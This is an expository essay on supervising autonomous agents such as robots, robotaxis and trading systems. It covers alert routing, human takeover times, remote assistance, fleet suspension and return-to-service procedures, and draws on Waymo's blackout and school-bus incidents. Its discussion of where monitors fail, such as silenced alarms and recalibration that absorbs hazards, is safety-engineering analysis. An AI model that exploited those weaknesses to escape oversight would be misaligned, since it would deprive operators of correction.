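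Grouping alerts from a fleet of robots can help operators diagnose a fault. Suppose a cleaning crew polishes the floor of one hall and 40 robots report weak braking within ten minutes. A single alert that reads "40 robots, all in hall B, since 9:05" is quicker to take in than 40 separate ones, and it suggests that the fault is in the floor and not in the brakes. But grouping could hide a robot whose brakes really are failing, so the system should list the robots in the group and send a separate alert for any that behaves differently from the rest, such as one that still brakes badly after it leaves the hall.

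Most plant alarms clear once the operator fixes the problem. If a tank level is too high, for example, the operator lowers it and the alarm clears. But when the environment changes lastingly, the monitor may stay in alarm until someone retrains or recalibrates it. Dunn and Sands mention an alarm that had been active for 13 years. While the monitor stays in alarm, it can't signal a second change.

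Operators will want to silence the monitor's alarm. Industrial plants allow this through "shelving", which hides an alarm for a limited time. Plants are also advised to review which alarms operators shelve most. Shelving an agent's alarm should restrict the agent until the alarm returns, for example by lowering its speed limit, because the agent is running without part of its protection.

### When nobody responds

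An alert sent to a group is easy for everyone to ignore. Knight's 97 emails went to a group. In the Swedish emergency departments, nobody was specifically responsible for the central screens, and almost all the staff Johansson and colleagues interviewed thought the whole team shared the responsibility. One physician described colleagues ignoring an alarm because they thought it was someone else's problem.

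Each alert should go to one named person, and pass to another if the first doesn't respond. These handovers have to happen within the time the agent can safely wait for a decision. If a drone can hover safely for ten minutes, it might alert its operator at once, a second operator after one minute and a supervisor after three. If nobody has made a decision after five minutes, it lands, with half of its hovering time left in case the first landing spot is unsuitable.

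Pressing "acknowledge" shouldn't stop this process for good. Dunn and Sands describe operators who acknowledge chattering alarms with their backs to the console. It would be safer to pause the countdown briefly when someone acknowledges the alert and to end it only when that person picks one of the choices. Similarly, the Swedish monitors let staff confirm the most severe alarms only at the bedside, where they will also see the patient.

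Sometimes there isn't time to ask an operator. Even for the most severe alarms, a quarter of the responses in Sweden took longer than 33 seconds, and confirming an alarm is only the first step. A system that needs a decision within half a minute can't rely on an operator to respond in time, so it has to act first and alert them afterwards. If there are a few minutes, it can tell the operator what it will do at the deadline unless they choose something else. That default must not be to let the agent carry on, because a lack of response would then count as approval.

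Responding automatically doesn't remove the base-rate problem. At the calculation's starting figures of 100 false alarms for every 0.9 real ones, the system responds about 112 times for each real change it catches. The response is worthwhile only if the loss it prevents is more than 112 times the loss from responding once. Driving slower for a few seconds easily meets this condition when people are nearby. Selling a whole portfolio at a 1% loss would meet it only if a real change threatened a loss greater than the portfolio's value. A trading system might therefore block new orders automatically, as the first stage of a kill switch does, and leave the decision to sell to a person.

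## Can a person take over in time?

After an alert, a person can take over in three ways. They can take direct control and drive the machine, either from inside it or over a network. They can give remote advice by answering a question or suggesting a path, which the agent then carries out. Or they can decide only whether the system should stop or continue.

| Kind of takeover | Example | Time usually available | Main weakness |
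|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | A driver grabs the steering wheel | Seconds | The person was not paying attention, or is out of practice |
| Remote advice | A worker confirms that a junction is clear | Seconds to minutes, if the machine can wait safely | The answer may be late or wrong |
| Stop or continue | A company calls its cars off the road before a storm | Minutes to days | Stopping costs money, so people put it off |

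People are seldom quick enough to prevent the first harm. The warehouse robot had less than a second to respond, which is too short for anyone to read an alert. The fallback has to give people time to take over, ideally by slowing or stopping the machine before they do.

### What supervising a machine does to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why the person is badly placed to help even then. She was writing mainly about process plants, but her argument applies to any machine that does the routine work and leaves a person to step in when it fails.

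A supervisor's attention lapses first, because there is very little to watch when a robot works properly for weeks. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even motivated people could not monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it.

Skill also fades without use, so an operator who once ran the plant by hand but has since only watched it may be a beginner again at the controls. Yet the operator has to take over when something is wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing lately. Bainbridge noted that some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone responding to an alert doesn't get that preparation.

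Taking over after an unannounced change is also hard because nobody has practised for it. If a hospital switches to a new blood test, a clinician who takes over from a dosing aid may know how to calculate a dose but still read the new results on the old scale. Bainbridge accepted that nobody can train people for unknown faults, and recommended teaching them general problem-solving. She also suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training of this kind, since they get the least practice.

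### How long drivers take

Driving researchers have measured takeovers in detail. In a typical test, a car drives itself until it gives a takeover request, such as a beep, and the researchers time the driver's response. These tests measure people, so most of their findings should apply whether or not the machine was trained with reinforcement learning.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. On average, drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device, and when they were not looking at something else. They were also faster if the request came as a sound or vibration, and if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. An operator who meets an unannounced change has had no such practice. The effect of urgency suggests that some drivers responded slowly because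 they saw no reason to hurry, and Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability from their motivation.

Average takeover times don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers matter most for safety. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover time were highly correlated, so conditions that slow the average driver also make takeover times vary more. Two of the same researchers warn in a presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the means in their analysis, and add that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

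As an invented example, suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. Half of the drivers would take over within 2.7 seconds, but one in 20 would need more than 5.8 seconds and one in 100 more than 8. At 30 metres per second on a motorway, drivers would travel an average of 90 metres before taking over, and the slowest one in 100 would travel more than 240. If a distraction doubled both the mean and the standard deviation, the slowest one in 100 would travel more than 480 metres.

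Average takeover times also vary a lot between systems. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) cites an analysis of 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. A designer who uses one manufacturer's average for a different system could therefore be wrong by a factor of almost four, even before accounting for differences between people.

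A fast response can still be a bad one, as when a driver grabs the wheel within a second but steers the wrong way. Martens and Zhang note that their analysis covered only time. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier work in which takeover quality also depended on mental load and how well the driver understood the situation.

The same study describes one of the more promising models of how drivers respond, in which they accumulate evidence until they have enough to act, much as a cumulative-sum monitor does. In this model, an alert gives the driver only part of the evidence, and the driver still has to look for the rest. Many takeovers in real cars begin without a request because the driver notices the trouble first. These takeovers have no alert from which to time the response, so the study measures when the driver first acted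 relative to when the system disengaged.

### Driving and advising over a network

A remote operator faces the same difficulties and also depends on cameras and a network connection. Much of the public information about commercial practice comes from letters that robotaxi and truck companies sent to US senator Edward Markey in early 2026. His office summarises them in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

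Companies disclosed average one-way network delays ranging from about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, and Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 0.3-second delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 65 mph (105 km/h) travels almost nine metres in 0.3 seconds, so the operator sees the view from almost nine metres behind the car's current position. The operator's command then takes time to reach the car.

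Tesla reduces this risk by limiting speed. According to Tesla's letter, remote staff may take direct control only as a last resort and only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph (16 km/h). At 10 mph, the car travels 1.3 metres during a 0.3-second delay. Such control is useful for moving a stranded car, but not for avoiding a collision.

Most of the other companies say that their staff only advise. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, says that its trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. If nobody responds to a request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's staff also advise without driving, although specially trained staff have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. By February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

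Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 0.15 seconds for staff in the US and 0.25 seconds for staff in the Philippines. Senator Markey's office considers the longer delay a safety risk. It would be one if staff drove the cars directly, but it makes little difference to advice. Waymo's letter to Markey puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds", so an extra tenth of a second each way is a small part of the total. The delay figures don't address the separate objection that staff abroad may not know enough about American roads.

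Even a quick connection can be too late if the car doesn't wait for it, as in the Cruise collision. Koopman later argued that the car should have needed permission to move. When a Waymo car asks staff to confirm a collision, the alert should reach them in about a tenth of a second, but the car pulls over whether or not they confirm it. Pulling over without confirmation avoids leaving the car in traffic if nobody answers, but it relies on the car's software to detect anyone trapped underneath.

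### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote advice can also make a correct decision worse. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a case from Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for it. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

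The car then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Several human drivers passed the bus in the meantime. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no collision.

The investigators have not yet explained why the worker gave the wrong answer. Markey's office wonders whether the worker saw outdated information because of a slow connection, but this seems unlikely because the car was stationary, and the bus still had its stop arms out when the car passed it. The worker was in the US, so the use of staff abroad can't explain this case.

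The companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on that, and the case does show a limit to the safeguard. If a worker suggests a path through a parked van, the car can check the path against its sensors. But the car in Austin had requested help because its software couldn't settle the question, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. One remedy would be to require a second worker to agree before the car drives on, while letting one worker's answer keep it stopped. A few seconds' delay is much less harmful than passing a bus that is loading children, though the rule would double the staff time for each such question.

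Waymo had already recalled its software in December 2025 because of how its cars behaved around school buses. Whether to put the cars back on those roads is a question about return to service.

### The San Francisco blackout

Three weeks before the wrong answer in Austin, Waymo's remote staff were late in answering many requests from cars in San Francisco. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic signals went dark across it. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but in some cases a car asks remote staff to confirm that it can go and waits for a reply.

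Waymo (2026) described how the evening unfolded in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) adds text messages between San Francisco's mayor and Waymo's chief executive.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 pm | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
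| About 3 pm | Waymo begins to bring cars back to depots because its own buildings have lost power |
| 4 pm | Waymo tells a newspaper that its service is still running |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level, and answers slow down |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts that a Waymo car is blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and starts to park or recall its cars |
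| 8:24 pm | The chief executive texts that all the reported locations are clear |
| The next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a "concentrated spike" in requests for help created a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo doesn't say in either account whether reinforcement learning helped control the cars. The problem arose from relying on people to answer requests, as any agent that calls for help when uncertain would.

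Waymo at first withheld the number of stalled cars, and its representative cited trade secrets at a public conference on 9 January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it released the figures. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it.

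SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is the number of stops, not cars. Only 829 cars were in the area, so many must have stopped more than once. Waymo also notes that the total includes stops for reasons other than dark signals, such as ordinary congestion, so we can't tell from it how many cars were stuck at dark signals.

The harm to emergency services is clearer. SFCTA's summary of a city hearing in March describes at least three cars that obstructed emergency crews. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Cars also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. First responders had to move two cars themselves. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.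 A state law taking effect that July would require companies to connect such callers to a person within 30 seconds.

Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* states that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo blames the backlog and doesn't mention a lost connection in its filing. Most of the stopped cars later drove on by themselves, which fits a delay better than a long loss of contact, but some may still have lost their connection.

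### What the critics and the company disagree about

Philip Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once. He said the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have problems. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and used to advise the US road-safety regulator, was more concerned with the remote staff. She told Cyprus Mail that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup for a catastrophic failure. Both want companies to meet extra conditions once their fleets exceed a certain size.

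At the hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption. But it stresses that its cars handled the vast majority of dark traffic signals correctly, and it told the state commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the new rules to address.

Koopman's criticism of the timing is well founded. Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend service after requests had clearly exceeded what its staff could handle. After the suspension, a car at the far end of the blackout still has to cross dark junctions to reach its depot, and may ask for confirmation again on the way. The later the company decides to suspend service, the more of these trips compete for staff attention with requests already waiting.

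Waymo's choice to keep the service running is easier to defend for the hours before 5 pm, when the cars were handling the outage and people still needed transport. A rule to stop at the first dark signal would shut the service down for every minor power cut. A limit on the number of unanswered requests would have allowed the service to run through the quiet afternoon and stopped it in the evening.

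Waymo has adopted a similar approach. Sudden increases in requests about dead signals now trigger an internal alert. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to send fewer requests. At the hearing, the company described better training for the hotline and a way to prioritize problems, but it declined to say how many extra staff it had hired for surges.

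These changes deal mainly with blackouts. An alert on the total number of unanswered requests would also work for a change in the environment that nobody anticipated.

### Why staffing for ordinary days fails

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo keeps the rate of help requests secret, so the following calculation uses an invented rate to illustrate the problem. It is not an estimate of what happened in San Francisco.

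Suppose each car sends one request an hour, and each request takes up a minute of a worker's time. The average number of workers busy at once is

$$a = N r s$$

where $N$ is the number of cars, $r$ the requests per car per hour and $s$ the hours of work per request. This gives 3,000 × 1 × 1/60 = 50 busy workers. If the cars send their requests independently, the number varies with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{50}$, or 7. A staff of 70 is almost three standard deviations above the average. By the standard formula for such queues, known as Erlang C, only about one request in 200 would have to wait at all, and those would wait about three seconds on average.

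Now suppose something changes in one city and the 600 cars there each start sending four requests an hour. Those cars need 40 workers, and the 2,400 cars elsewhere still need 40. The total of 80 exceeds the staff, although four-fifths of the fleet is behaving normally. The backlog at first grows by ten requests a minute. Because a waiting car doesn't send new requests, the backlog levels off once the average wait reaches about 3.6 minutes.

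At that point, about 250 cars are waiting. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, more than half of these cars are in cities where nothing has changed. If the strange conditions make each request from the affected city take two minutes instead of one, the average wait rises to about 15 minutes.

Requests for help are not always independent, because a shared change raises the request rate for every car that meets it. Independent requests largely average out across a large fleet, so a modest margin of spare staff is enough to handle them, but that margin is far too small when a shared change occurs. Many copies of a policy can fail together for the same reason, although here the copies are correctly asking for help.

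The number of staff may not fully explain the San Francisco backlog. Even if all 7,000 crossings had produced a request within a single hour, 70 workers handling only these requests would have had 36 seconds for each. That should have been enough if answers normally take "a matter of seconds". Perhaps the questions took much longer in the chaos, or the congestion produced many other kinds of requests. Few workers may also have been available to answer, since Waymo's system sends each request only to someone with the right certificate.

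In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are also inadequate when demand exceeds capacity, which can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. Some of the robotaxis were blocking others. If staff respond first to the car at the back of such a line, it still can't move and may request help again. They would have to free the front car first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

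Extra staff help, as Cummings argues, but a company can't keep enough people on duty to assist every car at once, and people called in for an emergency have had no time to understand the situation. It is usually better to reduce the number of decisions people have to make. A supervisor can mark a whole region as blacked out, which replaces thousands of separate questions with one decision. But a supervisor who marks a region wrongly misleads hundreds of cars, rather than the single car misled when a worker wrongly clears a junction.

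The cars also need somewhere safe to wait. According to Smith, a car that pauses in a lane of traffic in a way a human driver would not arguably fits the industry's "level 3" label better than "level 4". Level 3 is for vehicles that need a person to take over on request, while level 4 is for vehicles that can reach a safe condition without one. Aurora's rule that a truck's safety must not depend on an answer is the right test, though it is probably harder to meet in a crowded junction than on a freeway with a shoulder.

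### Deciding to stop a fleet

Deciding to stop takes less skill and local knowledge than driving a car, and the people deciding may have much more time. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but it suspended the service only after 11 am, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026). The mayor counted at least five cars stuck on flooded streets. One passenger sat in a flooded junction while other drivers honked, and remote staff took half an hour to move her car into the right-hand lane.

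The following Monday, with more storms forecast, Waymo stopped its service at 4 am, before the worst of the weather, so it did not have to free cars from the water one by one. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company had been talking to the mayor for several days.

When a change is unannounced, the company has to act on signs from its own operation, such as unanswered requests or several similar alarms from one district. It also has to weigh a visible loss of business against a harm that may never happen and would fall mostly on other people. Koopman raises this conflict in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. The Austin school district asked Waymo not to operate during school-bus hours, and Waymo refused. Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to stand down when it has proof that its cars are breaking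 the rules of the road, and points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

A company would do best to write such criteria before it needs them, and to name one person on each shift who may stop the fleet without asking permission. Otherwise the decision to stop will probably wait for a meeting, as it did with the freeway construction zones.

### When no person is fast enough

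In fast trading, a person can't take direct control in time, because an agent can send hundreds of orders before even an attentive trader has understood an alert. Having the agent propose orders for a person to approve fails too, because the price will have moved before anyone can respond. A person is also too slow to correct a walking robot that has begun to fall. Both cases need automatic limits, and a person's first role is to set them in advance, for example by choosing how much a trading agent may buy or lose and how many orders it may send per second.

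But people who are too slow to stop a single order can still stop an incident. If someone at Knight Capital with clear authority to use a working kill switch had pressed it after ten seconds, the firm would have held about $25 million of unwanted positions instead of more than $6 billion.

Once the orders have stopped, a person must decide what to do with the remaining positions and judge whether the prices reflect a real event or the firm's own trades. These decisions can take minutes, or longer if the firm has enough capital to wait. They depend on things the agent may never have observed, such as a phone call to the exchange or a lender's patience.

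## When should control go back to the agent?

After a temporary disturbance, a stopped agent can resume its old policy once conditions are back to normal. Waymo resumed service in San Francisco the day after the blackout, except where the power was still out. After a novelty, which is a lasting change, waiting does not make the old policy safe again. If a warehouse has permanently switched to boxes twice as heavy, a robot using its old policy will still brake too late, no matter how long it has been stopped.

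Sometimes people can undo the change, for instance by cleaning a smudged lens. Otherwise, engineers have to change the policy, or the operator has to restrict the agent to conditions it can still handle. A parked robot has no accidents whether or not the problem has been fixed, so a day without accidents after a halt is not evidence that it has been.

### A return procedure, step by step

The table shows the steps for returning the robot with the heavy boxes from its halt to normal work. The job titles are only examples, but each step needs one named person who can approve it.

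| Step | What people do | Condition for going on | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the cause | Test the brakes with and without the load | Braking is weak only with the new boxes | Maintenance engineer |
| Decide whether the change will last | Ask the supplier about future deliveries | A clear answer, or a decision to assume it will last | Site manager |
| Restrict or retrain | Lower the speed limit, and retrain the policy with heavy loads | The robot stops within its original distance | Head of engineering |
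| Test on data from after the change | Drive the new policy on a closed floor with loads left out of its training | Enough stops without a failure | Safety engineer from outside the retraining team |
| Run the agent without letting it act | Record the new policy's commands while the restricted system drives | An explanation for every large disagreement | The same safety engineer |
| Restore control in stages | Start with one robot, then ten, then the fleet | A set number of working hours without an overrun | Site safety manager |

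The first step can seem unnecessary when the cause looks obvious. Knight Capital's staff thought they knew the cause, and they made things worse by removing the wrong code. A convincing test takes away the suspected cause to see whether the fault disappears, then restores it to see whether the fault comes back. If the robot brakes normally when empty and badly when loaded, the load is the cause. If it also brakes badly when empty, it has another fault.

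Often nobody can tell yet whether a change will last. Assuming that it will is usually safer, because a mistake then means some lost work rather than an injury. A restriction suits this uncertainty because the operator can lift it if the old boxes come back. With the heavy load, the robot slows by only 0.75 metres per second each second. At 1.1 metres per second, it covers 0.55 metres in the half second before the alarm and another 0.81 metres while braking. The total of 1.36 metres is less than the 1.5 metres it needed at full speed with the lighter load.

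Waymo used a restriction in this way after the incident that led to its recall over flooded roads. It reported that on 20 April 2026 it used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from operating in conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The rest of the service could continue while Waymo developed a permanent fix, which it was still working on in early May.

How many test stops are enough? If the chance of a failure at each stop is $p$, the chance of $n$ stops without one is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that $p$ is below 1%, engineers need

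$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge 299$$

or roughly $3/p$ stops, all without a failure. For a failure rate of one in 10,000 they would need about 30,000 stops, which no closed test floor is likely to provide. The later steps have to supply the rest of the evidence while limiting what a failure can do.

The CFA Institute recommends "shadow mode" for trading, in which the agent runs but can't act. Shadow mode can expose a bad policy, but a good result doesn't show that a policy is safe, because the test leaves out the effects of the agent's own actions. An agent's mistakes tend to lead it into less familiar situations, and this can't happen while another system is in control. Similarly, a trading agent's unsent orders never move the price.

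Changing one thing at a time during the staged return, such as the number of robots or their speed, makes the cause of a new alarm easier to find. Anyone on shift should be able to reverse a stage, but only the named person can approve the next one.

The wording of the return condition can determine whether an agent regains control before anyone knows why it failed. Waymo's first restriction on freeway driving, in April 2026, was to last until certain operational mitigations were in place, which Waymo could achieve without knowing why the cars missed the closures. For the second restriction, in May, Waymo set the harder condition of identifying and addressing the root causes.

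### Why switching back needs a stricter test

A robot that slows down after an alarm may speed up again automatically. Letting it do so once the monitor's score falls below the alarm threshold can fail badly, because slowing down itself changes the score.

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when its score exceeds 5, and the score is proportional to speed.

| Floor | Score at full speed | Score at half speed |
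|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2 | 1 |
| Wet | 6 | 3 |

On the wet floor, the robot scores 6 and slows down. This lowers its score to 3, so it speeds up and scores 6 again. If each change of speed takes a second, the monitor raises 30 alarms a minute, although the floor has been wet the whole time.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using a lower threshold for switching back than for switching away. Since the score doubles when the speed doubles, the robot should return to full speed only if twice its present score would stay below 5. In general,

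$$\theta_{\text{return}} < \theta_{\text{alarm}} \times \frac{v_{\text{slow}}}{v_{\text{full}}}$$

which here gives a return threshold below 2.5. With a threshold of 2, the robot stays slow on the wet floor, where it scores 3, and speeds up once the floor is dry and the score drops to 1.

A single low score may be noise, so the designer might also require the score to stay below the return threshold for 30 seconds. Limiting the number of returns is useful too. If the robot has switched back three times in an hour and raised an alarm each time, the return rule is probably wrong for these conditions, and the robot should stay slow until a person has looked at it. A Simplex switch also needs a margin before it returns control. A robot that hands over to its backup 0.9 metres from an obstacle shouldn't hand back at 0.91.

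Returning control too early is usually worse than returning it too late, because an early return can injure someone, while a late one wastes time. But a long wait can also do harm, as when a dosing aid's fallback leaves a patient undertreated. In that case, a clinician should take over the dosing while others check the aid.

While a system is completely stopped, its monitor can't gather evidence about whether the agent is ready to resume control. A stationary robot's speed is perfectly predictable, and a trading agent with no orders or positions can't lose money. Before the agent resumes control, someone has to run a small test, such as braking the robot from walking pace on an empty floor.

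### Recalibrating the monitor

After a lasting change, engineers have to refit the monitor to the new conditions, or it may keep raising alarms about heavy boxes even when a retrained policy handles them well. But refitting can make a hazard part of the baseline. RAPT, the humanoid robot's monitor, sets each sensor channel's limit five standard deviations above the highest calibration score. Munn and colleagues explain that it therefore treats rare spikes during calibration as normal. Suppose the highest score on a dry floor is 4 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the limit is 6. An engineer then recalibrates on a floor where the robot occasionally slips. The highest score is now 9 and the standard deviation is 1, so the limit rises to 14. The monitor would miss both slips that score 9 and a failing brake that scores 12. One bad slip during calibration is enough to cause this, because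 the limit depends on the highest score.

Munn and colleagues calibrate on runs that they have verified as normal. After an unannounced change, confirming that the robot didn't fall isn't enough to verify a run. A monitor learns what is common, so people have to decide separately whether it is safe. For the warehouse robot, they could measure the stopping distance with a laser scanner and reject any calibration run in which it exceeds 1.5 metres. That limit should stay the same each time they refit the monitor.

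Engineers can also replay recordings of known faults through the refitted monitor and check that it still detects them. Old recordings may not resemble the new conditions, so a few new faults are worth staging, such as weakened brakes at walking pace. If the robot will keep carrying both light and heavy boxes and can weigh its load, a separate baseline for each is better than one loose enough to cover both.

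Engineers also have little evidence at first that a refitted monitor is reliable. Until they have collected enough normal runs for a useful guarantee on false alarms, the speed restriction provides some of the protection they would otherwise expect from the monitor.

### Retraining by engineers or by the agent

In the procedure above, engineers retrain the policy and release it only after tests. Balloch objects that some systems can't go offline for retraining, and that if data from the changed environment already exist, a deployed system has probably been performing badly while gathering them, which can be dangerous. The second objection is weaker if a person drives the robot or its speed is tightly limited during data collection.

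The alternative is online adaptation, in which the agent keeps learning while it works. It has to keep its old skills and also explore, trying actions other than the ones it currently rates best, to find out what has changed.

To find out which kinds of exploration help, Balloch tested eleven variants of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, most of which added a special exploration method. Each agent learned a simulated task, and then the environment changed without notice. Balloch counted the steps until the agent reached 95% of its best performance on the changed task. The last column converts the fastest result into working time at ten steps a second.

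| Change | Plain PPO (steps) | Fastest variant | Slowest variant | Fastest, in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 1.50 million | 0.97 million | 1.58 million | 27 |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly | 2.56 million | 0.90 million | 7.58 million | 25 |
| Lava replaces harmless walls | 0.65 million | 0.41 million | 0.77 million | 12 |
| A walking robot's thighs grow longer | 3.40 million | 1.66 million | 5.18 million | 46 |

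Agents adapted best when their exploration was random or deliberately varied. One of the most consistent methods adds noise to the policy network, and another encourages the agent to visit many different situations. Methods that reward curiosity about the effects of the agent's own actions did worse, possibly because they steer the agent away from changes it didn't cause.

These results measure speed of learning and provide little evidence about safety. When lava becomes deadly, touching it ends the run and the simulator starts another, so the agent can die as often as it needs to while learning. The measure counts steps, not deaths, but on a real machine each of those deaths would be an accident. The averages also include only runs in which the agent mastered both the original and the changed task, so they leave out the agents that never recovered. Trying varied and random actions helped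 most, but it is also the behaviour an operator would least want from a robot near people.

Balloch's WorldCloner reduces the need for real experience. It describes the environment as a set of explicit rules, such as which key opens the door. When an observation contradicts a rule, the system revises only that rule and trains the policy in a simulation based on the updated rules. WorldCloner and DreamerV2, which also learns from its own predictions, both recovered faster than PPO when the key changed and when lava became deadly. When lava became harmless, WorldCloner found the shorter route, but DreamerV2 never did. The agent must still encounter a change at least once before it can revise the rule.

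Even if learning were faster, an agent that updates itself every hour would no longer be the agent that the safety engineer approved, and each update would leave its monitor's calibration out of date. Online adaptation seems reasonable where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, as in recommending films. For a robot or a dosing aid, a compromise is to let a copy of the agent learn from new data and to put each new version through the same tests as one retrained by engineers.

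### Reopening a market after a halt

Stock exchanges have established rules for pausing and resuming trading. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, unless it is already 3:25 pm. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. If the price of a single share moves too far too quickly, trading in it pauses for five minutes.

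A paused share reopens through an auction. Traders submit orders during the pause, but no trades take place. The exchange publishes the likely price as orders arrive, then chooses the single price at which the most shares can trade. For example, if buyers want 500 shares at $20 and sellers offer 1,200, only 500 can trade. If buyers want 900 at $19 and sellers offer 900, the share reopens at $19. Publishing the likely price lets people notice an absurd result and respond before anyone loses money.

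Trading pauses didn't work well on 24 August 2015. US exchanges imposed almost 1,300 of them in fewer than 500 shares and funds, so many of these reopened only to stop again, like the robot on the wet floor. The exchanges later tightened the rules. When a pause ends, trading now resumes only if the auction price falls within a set range around a reference price. Otherwise, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and widens the range.

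An orderly auction after a trading halt is evidence that buyers and sellers can agree on a price, but the trading agent may not be ready to return, because its estimates of volatility and trading costs may still come from the market before the halt. The firm therefore needs its own procedure for returning control to the agent. It might first check its positions against the exchange's records, then let the agent trade only to reduce them, and later allow small new orders. If many firms instead let their agents resume at full size as soon as the market reopens, the agents could together trigger another halt.

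### Waymo's school-bus recall

In autumn 2025, Waymo had to decide whether its cars could keep driving near school buses while it corrected a fault. The fault came from a change to the cars rather than to their environment. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo traces it to its own software release of 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the release, a car that had stopped for a school bus could determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo doesn't state whether reinforcement learning was involved.

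The first known case came on 22 September. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule. After validating it, the company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. All 3,067 affected vehicles already had the fix when Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to recall them.

In a letter of 20 November, lawyers for Austin's school district counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, the regulator asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned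 to (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed the fix was sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

The district pointed out that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's letter of 5 November reassuring it about the updates. Some cars didn't receive the fix until 17 November, so those five are weaker evidence than they seem. Later violations are better evidence, and the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Allowing for holidays, about five weeks of school had passed since the letter, so the old rate would have produced seven or eight new violations instead of five. That difference is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

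At least one of the new violations had a different cause, which was the remote worker's wrong answer on 12 January. The NTSB is also investigating an incident two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route. A correction to how the cars handle blocking a bus could have worked as intended and still left other ways for them to pass one illegally.

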